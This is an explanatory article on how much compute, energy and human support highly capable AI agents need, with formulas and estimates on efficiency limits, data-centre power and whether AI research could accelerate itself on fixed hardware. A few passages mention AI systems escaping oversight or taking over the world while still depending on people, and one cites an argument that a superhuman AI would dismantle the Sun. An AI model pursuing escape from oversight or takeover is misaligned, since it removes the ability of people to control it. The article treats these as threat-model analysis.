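# The resource and dependency requirements of highly capable AI agents

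## What it means for an AI agent to need something

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searching the web, writing and running code, or sending commands to a machine. Most current agents combine a large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text and other data to produce similar output, with software that lets the model use tools. Agents run on chips that need electricity, and much of what they can do depends on knowledge that people worked out and wrote down. People also own the data centres, repair the cooling systems and pay the bills.

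Economists, philosophers and writers on AI risk disagree about how an AI system's needs change as it becomes more capable. Some expect a sufficiently intelligent system to need very little from anyone else. Others expect its needs to persist, or to grow with the amount of work it takes on. They disagree partly about facts, such as how little energy a computation can use, and partly because the word "need" covers several different relations between a system and its surroundings.

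### Capability, requirement and dependency

Capability is how well a system performs cognitive tasks such as reasoning, planning, designing and persuading. A requirement is an input without which the system cannot run, or cannot complete a given task. For example, every agent requires electricity to run, but an agent requires a sample of a new alloy only if it has to find out whether that alloy cracks under load.

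A dependency is a requirement met by someone or something outside the agent's control. An agent whose operator buys power from a utility depends on that utility. If the agent ran its own solar farm, it would need just as much energy but would no longer depend on the utility. It might instead depend on whoever makes replacement panels.

An AI model requires computation for both training and inference. In training, developers pass enormous quantities of data through a network and adjust its numerical parameters until its output improves. Inference runs the finished model whenever it does any work. Developers pay for training before the model is useful to anyone, whereas the cost of inference recurs with every task and rises with the number of copies at work. A thief who copies a model's parameters avoids the cost of training but still needs chips to run the model. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency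 vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research done by AI systems and counts only inference computation, since that is what runs the automated researchers.

A simple formula gives the amount of cognitive work a stock of chips can yield. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the number of copies of an AI that a firm can run as AK/c, where K is the firm's inference compute, c is the compute one copy uses, and A is the quality of the algorithms. Doubling A doubles the number of copies the same chips can run, but a firm with no inference compute can't run any copies, however good its algorithms are.

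### Use per task, total demand and supply

Whether a more capable agent needs less can mean three things: whether capability reduces the amount of an input each task takes, whether it reduces total demand for that input across all the tasks agents perform, and whether it changes who can supply the input. People often answer one of these questions and treat the others as settled.

Resource use per task and total demand can move in opposite directions. If better methods halve the computation a task takes, and the lower cost leads people to give agents three times as many tasks, total computation rises by half. Whether demand responds that strongly is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between inputs.

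Capability can also raise demand directly, by letting AI do work that no AI could do before. Tadepalli's model shows this by separating two kinds of progress. Tadepalli uses "capability" more narrowly than usual, to mean the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all, and "efficiency" to mean the research output per unit of computation on tasks already automated. If capability in this sense rises while efficiency stays the same, a fixed stock of computation has to cover more tasks, so demand on that stock increases and each task gets less.

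Who supplies an input is a separate question from how much of it an agent needs. An agent that learns to direct robots in replacing failed cooling pumps no longer needs technicians for that job, but it still uses as many pumps as before. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, points out that people might keep building and maintaining power plants themselves even if AI systems could do it, in which case the systems would still depend on people. Who supplies an input therefore depends partly on ownership and on what people choose to hand over, and measuring a model's reasoning can't reveal either.

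### Substitutes, complements and bottlenecks

Two inputs are substitutes when more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements when each is worth little without the other. A delivery firm with better route planning burns less fuel, so planning substitutes for fuel. A driver and a van are complements. The same pair of inputs can behave in both ways. Once the firm has found the shortest route, more planning saves no more fuel. Fuel is then the bottleneck, the scarce input that limits output however much of the others the firm adds.

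In an interview with Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, the economist Phil Trammell and his interviewer Anson Ho discuss GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. No number of GPT-3 copies could carry on AI research alone, and adding copies to a large human staff would not speed up the research without limit. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) makes a similar point about computers. People today have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide which hypothesis to test.

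Economists express the degree of substitution with a formula, the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, L is cognitive labour, and K is a physical input such as machines, energy or computation. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the physical input. The number r, which is at most 1, determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. The inputs are complements when r is below 0 (an elasticity below 1) and substitutes when r is above 0 (an elasticity above 1). When r = 0, the formula is called Cobb–Douglas and becomes Y = K^a × L^(1 − a).

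Suppose cognitive labour L grows without limit while the physical input K stays fixed. With a = 0.5 and a starting point of K = L = 1, output also starts at 1. If r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero as L grows, so the labour term vanishes from the bracket and output approaches a ceiling of K × a^(1/r), which for these values is 2^(−1/r). The ceiling is 2 at r = −1 and 2^5, or 32, at r = −0.2. If r is 0, output is the square root of L, which grows slowly but has no ceiling. If r is positive, output grows faster still.

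| r | Elasticity | Output at L = 100 | Output at L = 1,000,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 23.6 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 | about 250,000 | none |

Small differences in r thus have very large effects, though some appear only after large increases in labour. Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which uses the same formula and the same weight of 0.5, claims that values of r between −0.2 and 0 begin to give significantly different results at roughly a 100,000-fold increase in labour. That threshold is too high, because a thousandfold increase already gives an output of about 10 at r = −0.2 and 32 at r = 0.

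The ceiling also depends on the share of spending that the automated tasks account for at the start. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) derives a more general formula. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of all spending, and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity. A share of one half gives the earlier factors of 2 and 32. Software makes up about 2 per cent of US output, so at an elasticity of 0.5 infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 per cent. For all cognitive work, which the paper puts at a third of output, the gain is 50 per cent. But if the tasks accounted for nine tenths of spending, output could rise tenfold at the same elasticity, so a low ceiling depends partly on the assumption that cognition is not what the economy is short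 of now.

Human labour can also be the fixed input. In Tadepalli's model, a research staff with unlimited computation can produce at most h^(−1/(1 − σ)) times its unaided output, where h is the share of tasks that only humans can do and σ is the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is 4 times the unaided output when half of the tasks are human-only, and 100 times when a tenth are. The dependency becomes far less confining as h falls, but it still limits output as long as h is above zero.

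Counterintuitively, the formula implies that an agent gains more from extra materials as its thinking improves. At the starting point above, a small addition to K raises output by half the amount added. Once cognitive labour is limitless, the same addition raises output by twice the amount added at r = −1 and by 32 times the amount at r = −0.2, which makes the physical input 4 and 64 times as valuable at the margin, respectively. Its marginal value rises for every r below 1, so this holds even for an agent that can substitute thought for materials fairly easily.

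It is unclear how much of this applies to AI. Jones and Tonetti note that studies of capital and labour almost invariably find elasticities below 1. They also point out that the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, while computing power grew enormously, which they regard as just what an elasticity below 1 would produce. This evidence is suggestive, but the same share rose in the late 1990s, when computing power was also growing quickly, so more than one factor must have affected it.

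Forethought gives several reasons to distrust the extrapolation. Researchers have typically estimated r where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, but the argument about AI applies the result across many factors of ten. The estimates also concern adding workers, so they are weak evidence about making workers smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, possibly because firms invent methods that use whatever they have in abundance. And a formula with negative r treats every input as essential, whereas an agent that can reach a goal by several routes needs only one route free of shortages. The objection about range seems the most serious, since it applies equally to people who use the formula to predict no ceiling, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) does. That paper combines cognitive and physical inputs to research in the Cobb–Douglas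 form with a weight of 0.7 on cognition, so a thousandfold increase in cognitive labour multiplies research effort by about 126 with no new equipment, and further increases raise it without limit. For AI research itself, Whitfill and Wu found strong substitution with one way of setting up the data and strong complementarity with another.

The formula is also hard to apply to machines because it treats L and K as separate, while an AI system's cognitive labour comes from chips. Forethought gives the deliberately unrealistic example of unlimited AI systems that could do an experiment's arithmetic themselves, without the computer that would have run it, but those systems would also run on computers. If the supply of chips is fixed, L can grow only as fast as algorithms improve.

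The technical argument reflects two opposed views of where power comes from. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, locates it mostly in a system's surroundings, meaning shared knowledge, coordination with others and what a society permits its members to do. On the opposite view, enough intelligence can get around any particular shortage, for example by redesigning a product to use another material when one runs out. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's account of AI systems that grow without people relies on this happening repeatedly. In terms of the formula, Grace's view places a great deal among the inputs that cognition cannot replace, while the rival view treats r as something intelligence can raise by inventing new methods. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to how seriously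 economists take bottlenecks. Neither Grace nor Cotra holds the extreme position. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing what society knows, and Cotra allows that they might continue to need people for some time.

### Autonomy and self-sufficiency

An agent is autonomous to the extent that it can choose its next step and recover from its mistakes without supervision, and self-sufficient to the extent that it can keep itself running without outside supply. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in the time a skilled human would take, for a model to complete it half the time. Tadepalli reports that this length has doubled every four to seven months on software and research tasks. It is a rough measure of how long an agent can work alone, but it does not measure self-sufficiency, because every test relies on power from a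 data centre that people maintain.

An AI agent can be free of human oversight without being self-sufficient, and the reverse is also possible. An agent on rented servers might escape all oversight and still stop when the electricity company cuts off the building. A fully automated complex of mines, chip factories and power stations could in principle maintain itself for generations while its AI systems carried out human orders. Cotra defines self-sufficiency in the strict sense as a property of a population of AI systems together with its industry, and it hardly applies to a single program. Self-sufficiency also depends on the period considered. A data centre with a month of diesel can run for a month without deliveries, but it cannot make more diesel or replace its chips when they fail.

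Control over people is separate from both. Planned Obsolescence treats it as plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it securely while still relying on humans for essential physical work, much as a king may be unable to grow his own food.

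## Energy use and its physical limits

Physics constrains an agent's need for energy more precisely than its other needs. A chip represents each bit, a 1 or a 0, by the presence or absence of electric charge. To change a bit, the chip charges or drains a transistor and the wires attached to it, and nearly all the energy stored in that charge turns to heat. Moving information often costs more than calculating with it. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put a 16-bit arithmetic operation at about 1.5 × 10^-13 joules and fetching a single bit from memory at about 5 × 10^-12, over thirty times as much. (A joule is the energy a one-watt device uses in a second.)

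### Landauer's bound and the limits of chips

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Before the erasure the bit could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one, so the memory's entropy, a measure of how many states it could be in, falls. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the memory loses, which they do by absorbing heat. This minimum applies to any operation that erases information, whatever material the hardware is made of.

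Switching one logic gate in a current chip takes between 10^-16 and 10^-13 joules, which is 35,000 to 35 million times Landauer's minimum. Part of that gap has to remain, because random thermal motion would keep flipping a bit held in place by only the minimum energy. Ho and colleagues allow 10 to 100 times the minimum for reliability.

One estimate of how far CMOS, the technology behind almost all current processors, could improve comes from sampling many times from plausible ranges for the energy per switch, the number of transistors that switch in one operation (30 to 3,000), the length of wire and the voltage. The central result is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. After an adjustment for precision, that is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022. One standard deviation is a factor of five either way, so the remaining improvement could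 plausibly be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. Graphics processors had been doubling in efficiency about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 200-fold improvement would take about 21 years. Even then, each four-bit operation would release about 74,000 times Landauer's minimum, because it involves many switches and a lot of wire.

This estimate leaves out optical connections, analogue circuits and, most importantly, reversible computing. An ordinary AND gate destroys information, since an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A reversible circuit keeps enough extra output to reconstruct its inputs, so it erases nothing and Landauer's bound does not apply. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), this is the only way round the bound, and such computations have no known fundamental minimum energy. The circuits also have to move charge gradually, because abrupt switching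 wastes energy even when the logic is reversible. This makes them slow, so they need more hardware to do the same work in the same time. Ho and colleagues expect that chip makers would have to redesign their devices substantially. A designer much better than any human might manage this, so the 200-fold limit applies only to the technology the estimate covers.

The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, against 700 for an H100. The brain's efficiency advantage depends on how much computation it does, which nobody knows to within several orders of magnitude. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, but estimates around 10^15 are also common. At 10^15 the brain would do about 36 times as many operations per joule as an H100, and at 10^20 more than three million times as many. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are also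 unsure how much computation a machine would need relative to a brain. They give 80 per cent odds that the amount would be within four orders of magnitude of the brain's in either direction, a range that spans a factor of 100 million. The brain shows that human-level thought is possible on 20 watts, but not how close chips can come to that.

### Energy per task

A chip can serve many users at once, so energy per completed task is a better measure than the chip's power rating. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates from 13 sources and adjusts them all to include the server and the building's cooling and power losses, but not training, chip manufacture or idle machines. Much of the earlier disagreement came from differences in what people counted. Google, for example, gives 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) for a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant, but 0.10 Wh when it counts only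 the active AI chips.

| Task | Bahi's central estimate (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Time a 20-watt brain could run on the central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 1 minute |
| Answer with extended reasoning | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 14 minutes |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 7.5 hours |
| One session with a coding agent | 321 | 41–1,200 | 16 hours |
| One developer's day of agent use | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | 4.5 days |

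The chat figure is fairly reliable. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a study in the journal *Joule*, estimates a median of 0.31 Wh per query. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives 0.6 Wh for a free chatbot, but that includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

The figures for agents are much weaker because they rest on the usage logs of two people. *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink, covers eight weeks in which one of them, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, a coding agent. The prompts triggered more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). He estimates that this took about 170 kilowatt-hours, with a range of 70 to 330. An agent rereads everything in its working memory at each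 step, which accounted for 96 per cent of his tokens. Most of the uncertainty is about this rereading, because no provider discloses how much energy it takes. If each step adds the same amount of text and the agent discards nothing, a task with twice as many steps involves about four times as much rereading.

No provider has published energy measurements for its most capable agents, but researchers have measured the energy use of smaller models on their own machines. *AgentStop* (2026) reports about 3 Wh for a failed coding task on a consumer device. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), the median run used between 17 and 98 Wh depending on the type of engineering task, and run duration accounted for almost all of the difference. Using more energy does not reliably improve results. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compares direct queries to a model with systems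 of one, two and four agents, and finds that energy use generally rose with complexity while performance rarely rose to match.

The energy needed for a fixed task has fallen very quickly, partly because better algorithms need fewer operations. Google reports a 33-fold fall for its median text prompt between May 2024 and May 2025. But people give more capable systems larger tasks. By Bahi's figures, an agent task uses about 440 times as much energy as a short chat answer. Even after a 33-fold saving, an agent task would therefore use about 13 times as much energy as a short chat answer did before the saving.

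### Total demand and the rebound effect

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the most widely used worldwide totals for data-centre electricity consumption. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts consumption at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, an average draw of about 55 gigawatts, and projects 950 TWh for 2030. By the IEA's figures, these totals are 1.5 per cent and about 3 per cent of world electricity demand. Both include ordinary computing as well as AI. Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025, even though energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year.

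If energy per task falls tenfold and the number of tasks grows thirtyfold, total energy use triples. Similarly, a tenfold fall in energy per task combined with a 50 per cent rise in total energy use implies about fifteen times as many tasks of constant difficulty. This estimate is rough because the total includes training. Major providers reported that their active users tripled over the past year, so much of the extra work probably came from heavier use by each person.

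The rebound effect is the extra consumption that results from greater efficiency. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when it outweighs the energy saved. If the amount of work is proportional to efficiency raised to the power e, total energy use is proportional to efficiency raised to the power (e − 1), so greater efficiency increases energy use only if e is above 1. In the thirtyfold example, e is about 1.5. If e were 0.5, the same tenfold gain in efficiency would cut total energy use by about two thirds.

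AI's energy use has grown even though chips have become about 150 times more efficient since 2016, which The Climate Brink presents as a case of the Jevons paradox. But some of that growth came from AI becoming more capable, and would have occurred without any efficiency gains. Electricity is also too small a part of the cost for cheaper energy alone to change demand much. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000, so cutting the electricity bill by 90 per cent would lower the total by only about 8 per cent. Improvements that save energy raise demand mainly because they usually also let each chip do more work.

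A rebound can also end when people have as much of something as they can use. In *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), Kauf points out that the electricity data centres use today could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. Human attention limits agents much less, because nobody reads most of what agents process. The text Hausfather saw made up about 0.4 per cent of his tokens.

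### A million agents

A million agents running continuously at 1 kilowatt each would need 1 gigawatt. Over a year they would use 8.8 TWh, or about 1.8 per cent of what all data centres used in 2025. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle, which Amazon operates and Anthropic uses, as the largest operating site, with about 1,037 megawatts available for computing hardware in November 2026. The million agents would take up nearly all of that capacity. Epoch AI's estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. Cooling and other overheads add roughly another fifth to the power such a site needs.

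One kilowatt per agent is a reasonable round number, but the true figure could be well above or below it. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports an average of 1,406 watts for a whole machine running one coding agent on a model with 27 billion parameters. Commercial services share their machines among many users, which lowers the power per agent, but their models are often much larger, which raises it.

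At today's efficiency, a billion agents would need 1,000 gigawatts, over a quarter of the world's current electricity consumption. If chips reached Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the efficiency limit and the agents did no more computation than they do now, a million agents would need about 5 megawatts, and one gigawatt could run 200 million.

### How fast the supply can grow

Developers can build data centres faster than the power system can expand. A data centre takes two to three years to start operating, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two. The IEA says new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies, and it estimated in 2025 that about 20 per cent of planned data-centre projects were at risk of delay. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's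 summary of the agency's 2026 report, gives lead times of five years for gas turbines and two to three years for transformers. The IEA also notes that several jurisdictions have imposed moratoriums on new data centres while grid operators work through queued applications.

Some developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating power on site, mostly from natural gas. They then depend on turbine makers and gas suppliers instead of the grid. They also need 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre's demand, because the site has no backup from the grid. *The IEA Weighs in* reports that 5.6 gigawatts of about 70 gigawatts of proposed on-site capacity are under construction.

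Ostrovsky is more optimistic about supply. Power is cheap relative to chips, so companies that can afford the chips can probably outbid others for electricity. xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days. By shutting down partially at peak times, data centres could also free 76 gigawatts of existing US grid capacity while giving up only 0.25 per cent of their annual consumption, although Ostrovsky concedes that operators would already be doing this if it were easy.

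The power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If growth continued at that rate from New Carlisle's present size, a single site would need more power within 28 months than the largest US power plant can generate, which is about 7 gigawatts. However, the largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks should reach only 2.263 gigawatts in 2028, which implies a doubling time of about 16 months. Projects that have not yet broken ground could still make growth faster than that.

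Greater intelligence would shorten some of these delays more than others. AI tools can already help grid operators send more power through existing lines, and a capable system might design a transformer that is simpler to make. But turbine makers are expanding cautiously because they fear being left with idle factories, and firm long-term orders might speed them up more than better engineering could.

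### Whether intelligence could find better sources

A sufficiently capable AI system might discover a far better source of energy, and present supply limits would then be a poor guide to its future needs. In 1900, for example, nobody knew that uranium could yield millions of times more energy per kilogram than coal, so a forecaster who considered only known fuels would have missed nuclear power.

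Because energy is conserved, a source can only release energy that already exists in some store or flow, which allows a fairly complete account of what remains to be found. Einstein's E = mc² gives the total energy in a kilogram of anything, and fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7 per cent of it. Even a perfect way of turning matter into energy would therefore yield only about 140 times as much per kilogram as fusion. Converting energy to electricity leaves even less room for improvement. The best gas-fired plants turn about 60 per cent of their fuel's energy into electricity, so perfect conversion would less than double their output. Ordinary solar panels convert about a fifth of the sunlight that reaches them, so the most they could gain is about fivefold.

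These limits leave plenty of energy available. Sunlight reaches the Earth at tens of thousands of times the rate at which people use electricity. The equipment to collect and deliver energy is scarce, and a denser fuel would not necessarily change that. Fuel is already a small part of the cost of nuclear power, yet reactors remain slow and expensive to build. A more intelligent system would gain more from a collector it could manufacture quickly than from a new energy source, and known physics leaves much more room for such a collector.

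Heat eventually limits computing on Earth as well. Computers that released heat equal to 1 per cent of the sunlight the planet absorbs would warm it by roughly 0.7 °C, before any feedbacks, unless their energy came from sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. They would draw over 20,000 times the power that data centres use today. An agent whose needs went far beyond this would have to meet them off the planet. *On Eating the Sun* argues that a far superhuman AI would take apart the Sun, mainly for material to build computers and secondarily for power to run them.

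## Whether better reasoning can replace computation

An agent with a fixed supply of chips and power can still do more work if it finds ways to use less computation per task. For example, finding a name in an alphabetical list of a billion names takes 500 million comparisons on average if the agent reads from the top. If it starts in the middle and repeatedly discards the half that cannot contain the name, it needs at most 30. That is a far larger saving than a new generation of chips would bring. But no method that works by comparing names can guarantee success in fewer than 30 comparisons, so better reasoning cannot reduce that number further.

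### Saving computation and using more of it

AI developers save computation mostly through better training methods, which reach the same performance with fewer operations. They also use distillation, in which they train a small model to imitate a large model's answers. The small model can then do much of the same work and needs only a fraction of the computation to run, although somebody has to train the large model first.

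AI systems already contribute to these savings. Whitfill and Wu report that AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's agent built on a language model, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve has also improved circuits in production chips. Unlike a better algorithm, which works immediately on existing machines, a better circuit saves nothing until a factory has made the new chip.

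*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better hardware and algorithms together cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. However, the paper notes that more advanced systems may need much more computation, and that rivals in areas such as cyber-defence may respond to lower costs by using far more computation.

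One way capable systems use extra computation is to write out long intermediate steps before they answer, as reasoning models do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that switching to reasoning models is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation, but these models cost substantially more to run.

Systems can also make many attempts at the same problem. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. This uses 22 times the computation and only helps if the system can recognise a correct answer.

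Research uses still more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on the final training of models and 90 per cent on experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

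### How fast algorithms have improved

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. The best-known study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), compares more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023. It finds that the training computation needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every 8 months, a 22,000-fold reduction over the period.

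| Performance held fixed | Reported by | Yearly fall in computation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction (training) | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7-fold | 1.8–6.3 |
| Image recognition (training) | Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 1.4–8 |
| Score on a graduate-level science test (inference) | Tadepalli | 3.2-fold | 1.5–6.8 |
| Overall capability, counting all stages of development | Cunningham and colleagues | 3.5-fold and 10-fold (two estimates) | not given |
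| Text prediction, extrapolated to 2023 training budgets | Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | not given |
| Text prediction, small training budgets | Gundlach and colleagues | below 1.5-fold | not given |

The science-test estimate is the most relevant to how many agents a given stock of chips can run, but it is based on the prices of a few openly available models over about a year and a half. Prices themselves have fallen faster, 5- to 13-fold a year in estimates that Genewein and colleagues cite. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and competition between providers.

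Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold saving. They removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more computation it needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the computation. Their effects also overlapped, so together they reduced computation 7.9-fold, not the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying their separate savings. Even with generous allowances for untested inventions, the total was less than 100-fold.

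Comparing designs at different scales revealed most of the missing progress. From 2017 onwards, the transformer, the design behind current language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. It needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 training budgets gives a 352-fold saving for an early transformer. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data saved another 3.7-fold at that scale, and everything else saved 2.6-fold. These savings multiply to about 3,360-fold. The transformer and the better balance, whose savings both depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of the total in logarithmic terms.

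This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. The experiments also left out everything invented after 2023 and the selection of training data, which some researchers consider the main source of progress. Other researchers attribute much less to the transformer. *Algorithmic progress in language models* credits it with a sevenfold reduction in computation, equivalent to nearly two years of progress, and Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains to many small changes.

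If the finding is right, better algorithms and more computation are partly complements. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two formulas. In the usual one, capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so doubling either has the same effect. In an extreme scale-dependent version, capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. Once A exceeds T, improving the algorithms further has no effect until the developer uses more training compute.

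Better reasoning can probably replace some computation, but not all of it. A laboratory that stopped buying chips would still benefit from new discoveries at the scale it had already reached. But it would no longer gain from using old discoveries on ever larger machines, which according to Gundlach and colleagues produced most past progress.

### Problems that grow exponentially harder

For some problems, the computation needed grows very quickly however skilled the agent is. Suppose an agent must set n switches on or off to satisfy a long list of rules, each involving three switches. There are 2^n possible settings, so an agent that tries them all can handle only about 20 more switches on a computer a million times faster. The best methods with proven guarantees need roughly 1.31^n steps. For 100 switches, that is more than a billion billion times fewer steps, but the growth is still exponential,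 and the faster computer allows for about 51 more switches.

Many computer scientists believe that every method for this problem takes exponentially many steps in the worst case, a claim known as the exponential time hypothesis. Nobody has proved it, and Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have recently produced candidate refutations. Some other problems have been proved to take exponentially many steps in the worst case, whatever the method. One is working out which side wins from a given position in chess, generalised to a board of any size.

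These results concern exact answers to the hardest cases, so they limit agents less than they might seem to. A delivery company does not need the shortest possible route, and standard methods find routes within a few per cent of the shortest for many thousands of stops. Chess programs beat every human without having solved the game. Approximation does not help when an almost correct answer is useless. An encryption key with one wrong digit will not decrypt a message, so an agent much more intelligent than any human might still be unable to break well-designed encryption by computation alone.

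Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, notes that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs. He concludes that exponential growth in intelligence would require even faster growth in computing. But this depends on the scale of measurement. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a steadily rising rating represents an exponentially growing advantage.

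### Whether AI could accelerate AI research on fixed hardware

If AI systems could do all the work of human AI researchers, each improvement in algorithms would let the same chips run more of these systems, which could then find further improvements. The main dispute about computation is whether this loop could keep accelerating AI progress without new chips, a possibility known as a software intelligence explosion.

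Whitfill and Wu model the rate at which algorithms improve as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here θ is a constant, and F is research effort, which combines cognitive labour and compute for experiments through the production function given earlier. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement in the algorithms takes more effort than the last. As A rises, the number of AI researchers rises with it, while compute for experiments stays fixed. The condition for explosive growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, with γ as the weight on compute:

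| Elasticity | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

If cognitive labor and compute are complements, a fixed supply of compute caps research effort, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas become easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have produced an intelligence explosion by themselves.

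Researchers estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared changes in the ratio of compute to staff with changes in wages relative to the price of compute, assuming firms choose the cheapest mix of inputs. Staff numbers came from a commercial database, wages from company accounts and job advertisements, and compute prices from chip rental prices. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

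The second version of the analysis assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but the largest models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

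Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. Any other constant ratio would give the same estimates, but if the ratio varied, both could be wrong. The second is especially vulnerable because the assumption makes the number of large experiments constant. The first is based on better data, but adding training compute to the analysis changed the result, which should not have happened if its model were correct.

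#### How soon compute would become a bottleneck

Tom Davidson, in a research note for Forethought, accepts that compute may eventually limit research but expects this to happen late. He argues that researchers need experiments, but that better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. Progress did not slow noticeably over the past ten years, even though training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. It should have slowed if the only useful experiments were those near the size of the largest models.

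Davidson also thinks the ceilings implied by economists' usual estimates are implausibly low, such as the roughly sixfold limit at an elasticity of 0.7. He thinks unlimited numbers of superhuman researchers could do much better by designing smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and optimising every part of the software. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that making every researcher as good as the best would by itself speed up progress sixfold. He therefore thinks r is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at 32-fold or higher.

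Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year and without new hardware. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that gain would take about ten and a half years, so research would have to run more than ten times faster on average to achieve it in one. Research cannot speed up that much if r is below about −0.3. At r = −0.2, a 100,000-fold increase in cognitive labour makes research about 20 times faster. That is only about twice the required speed, so the gain could still take more than a year if ideas become harder to find.

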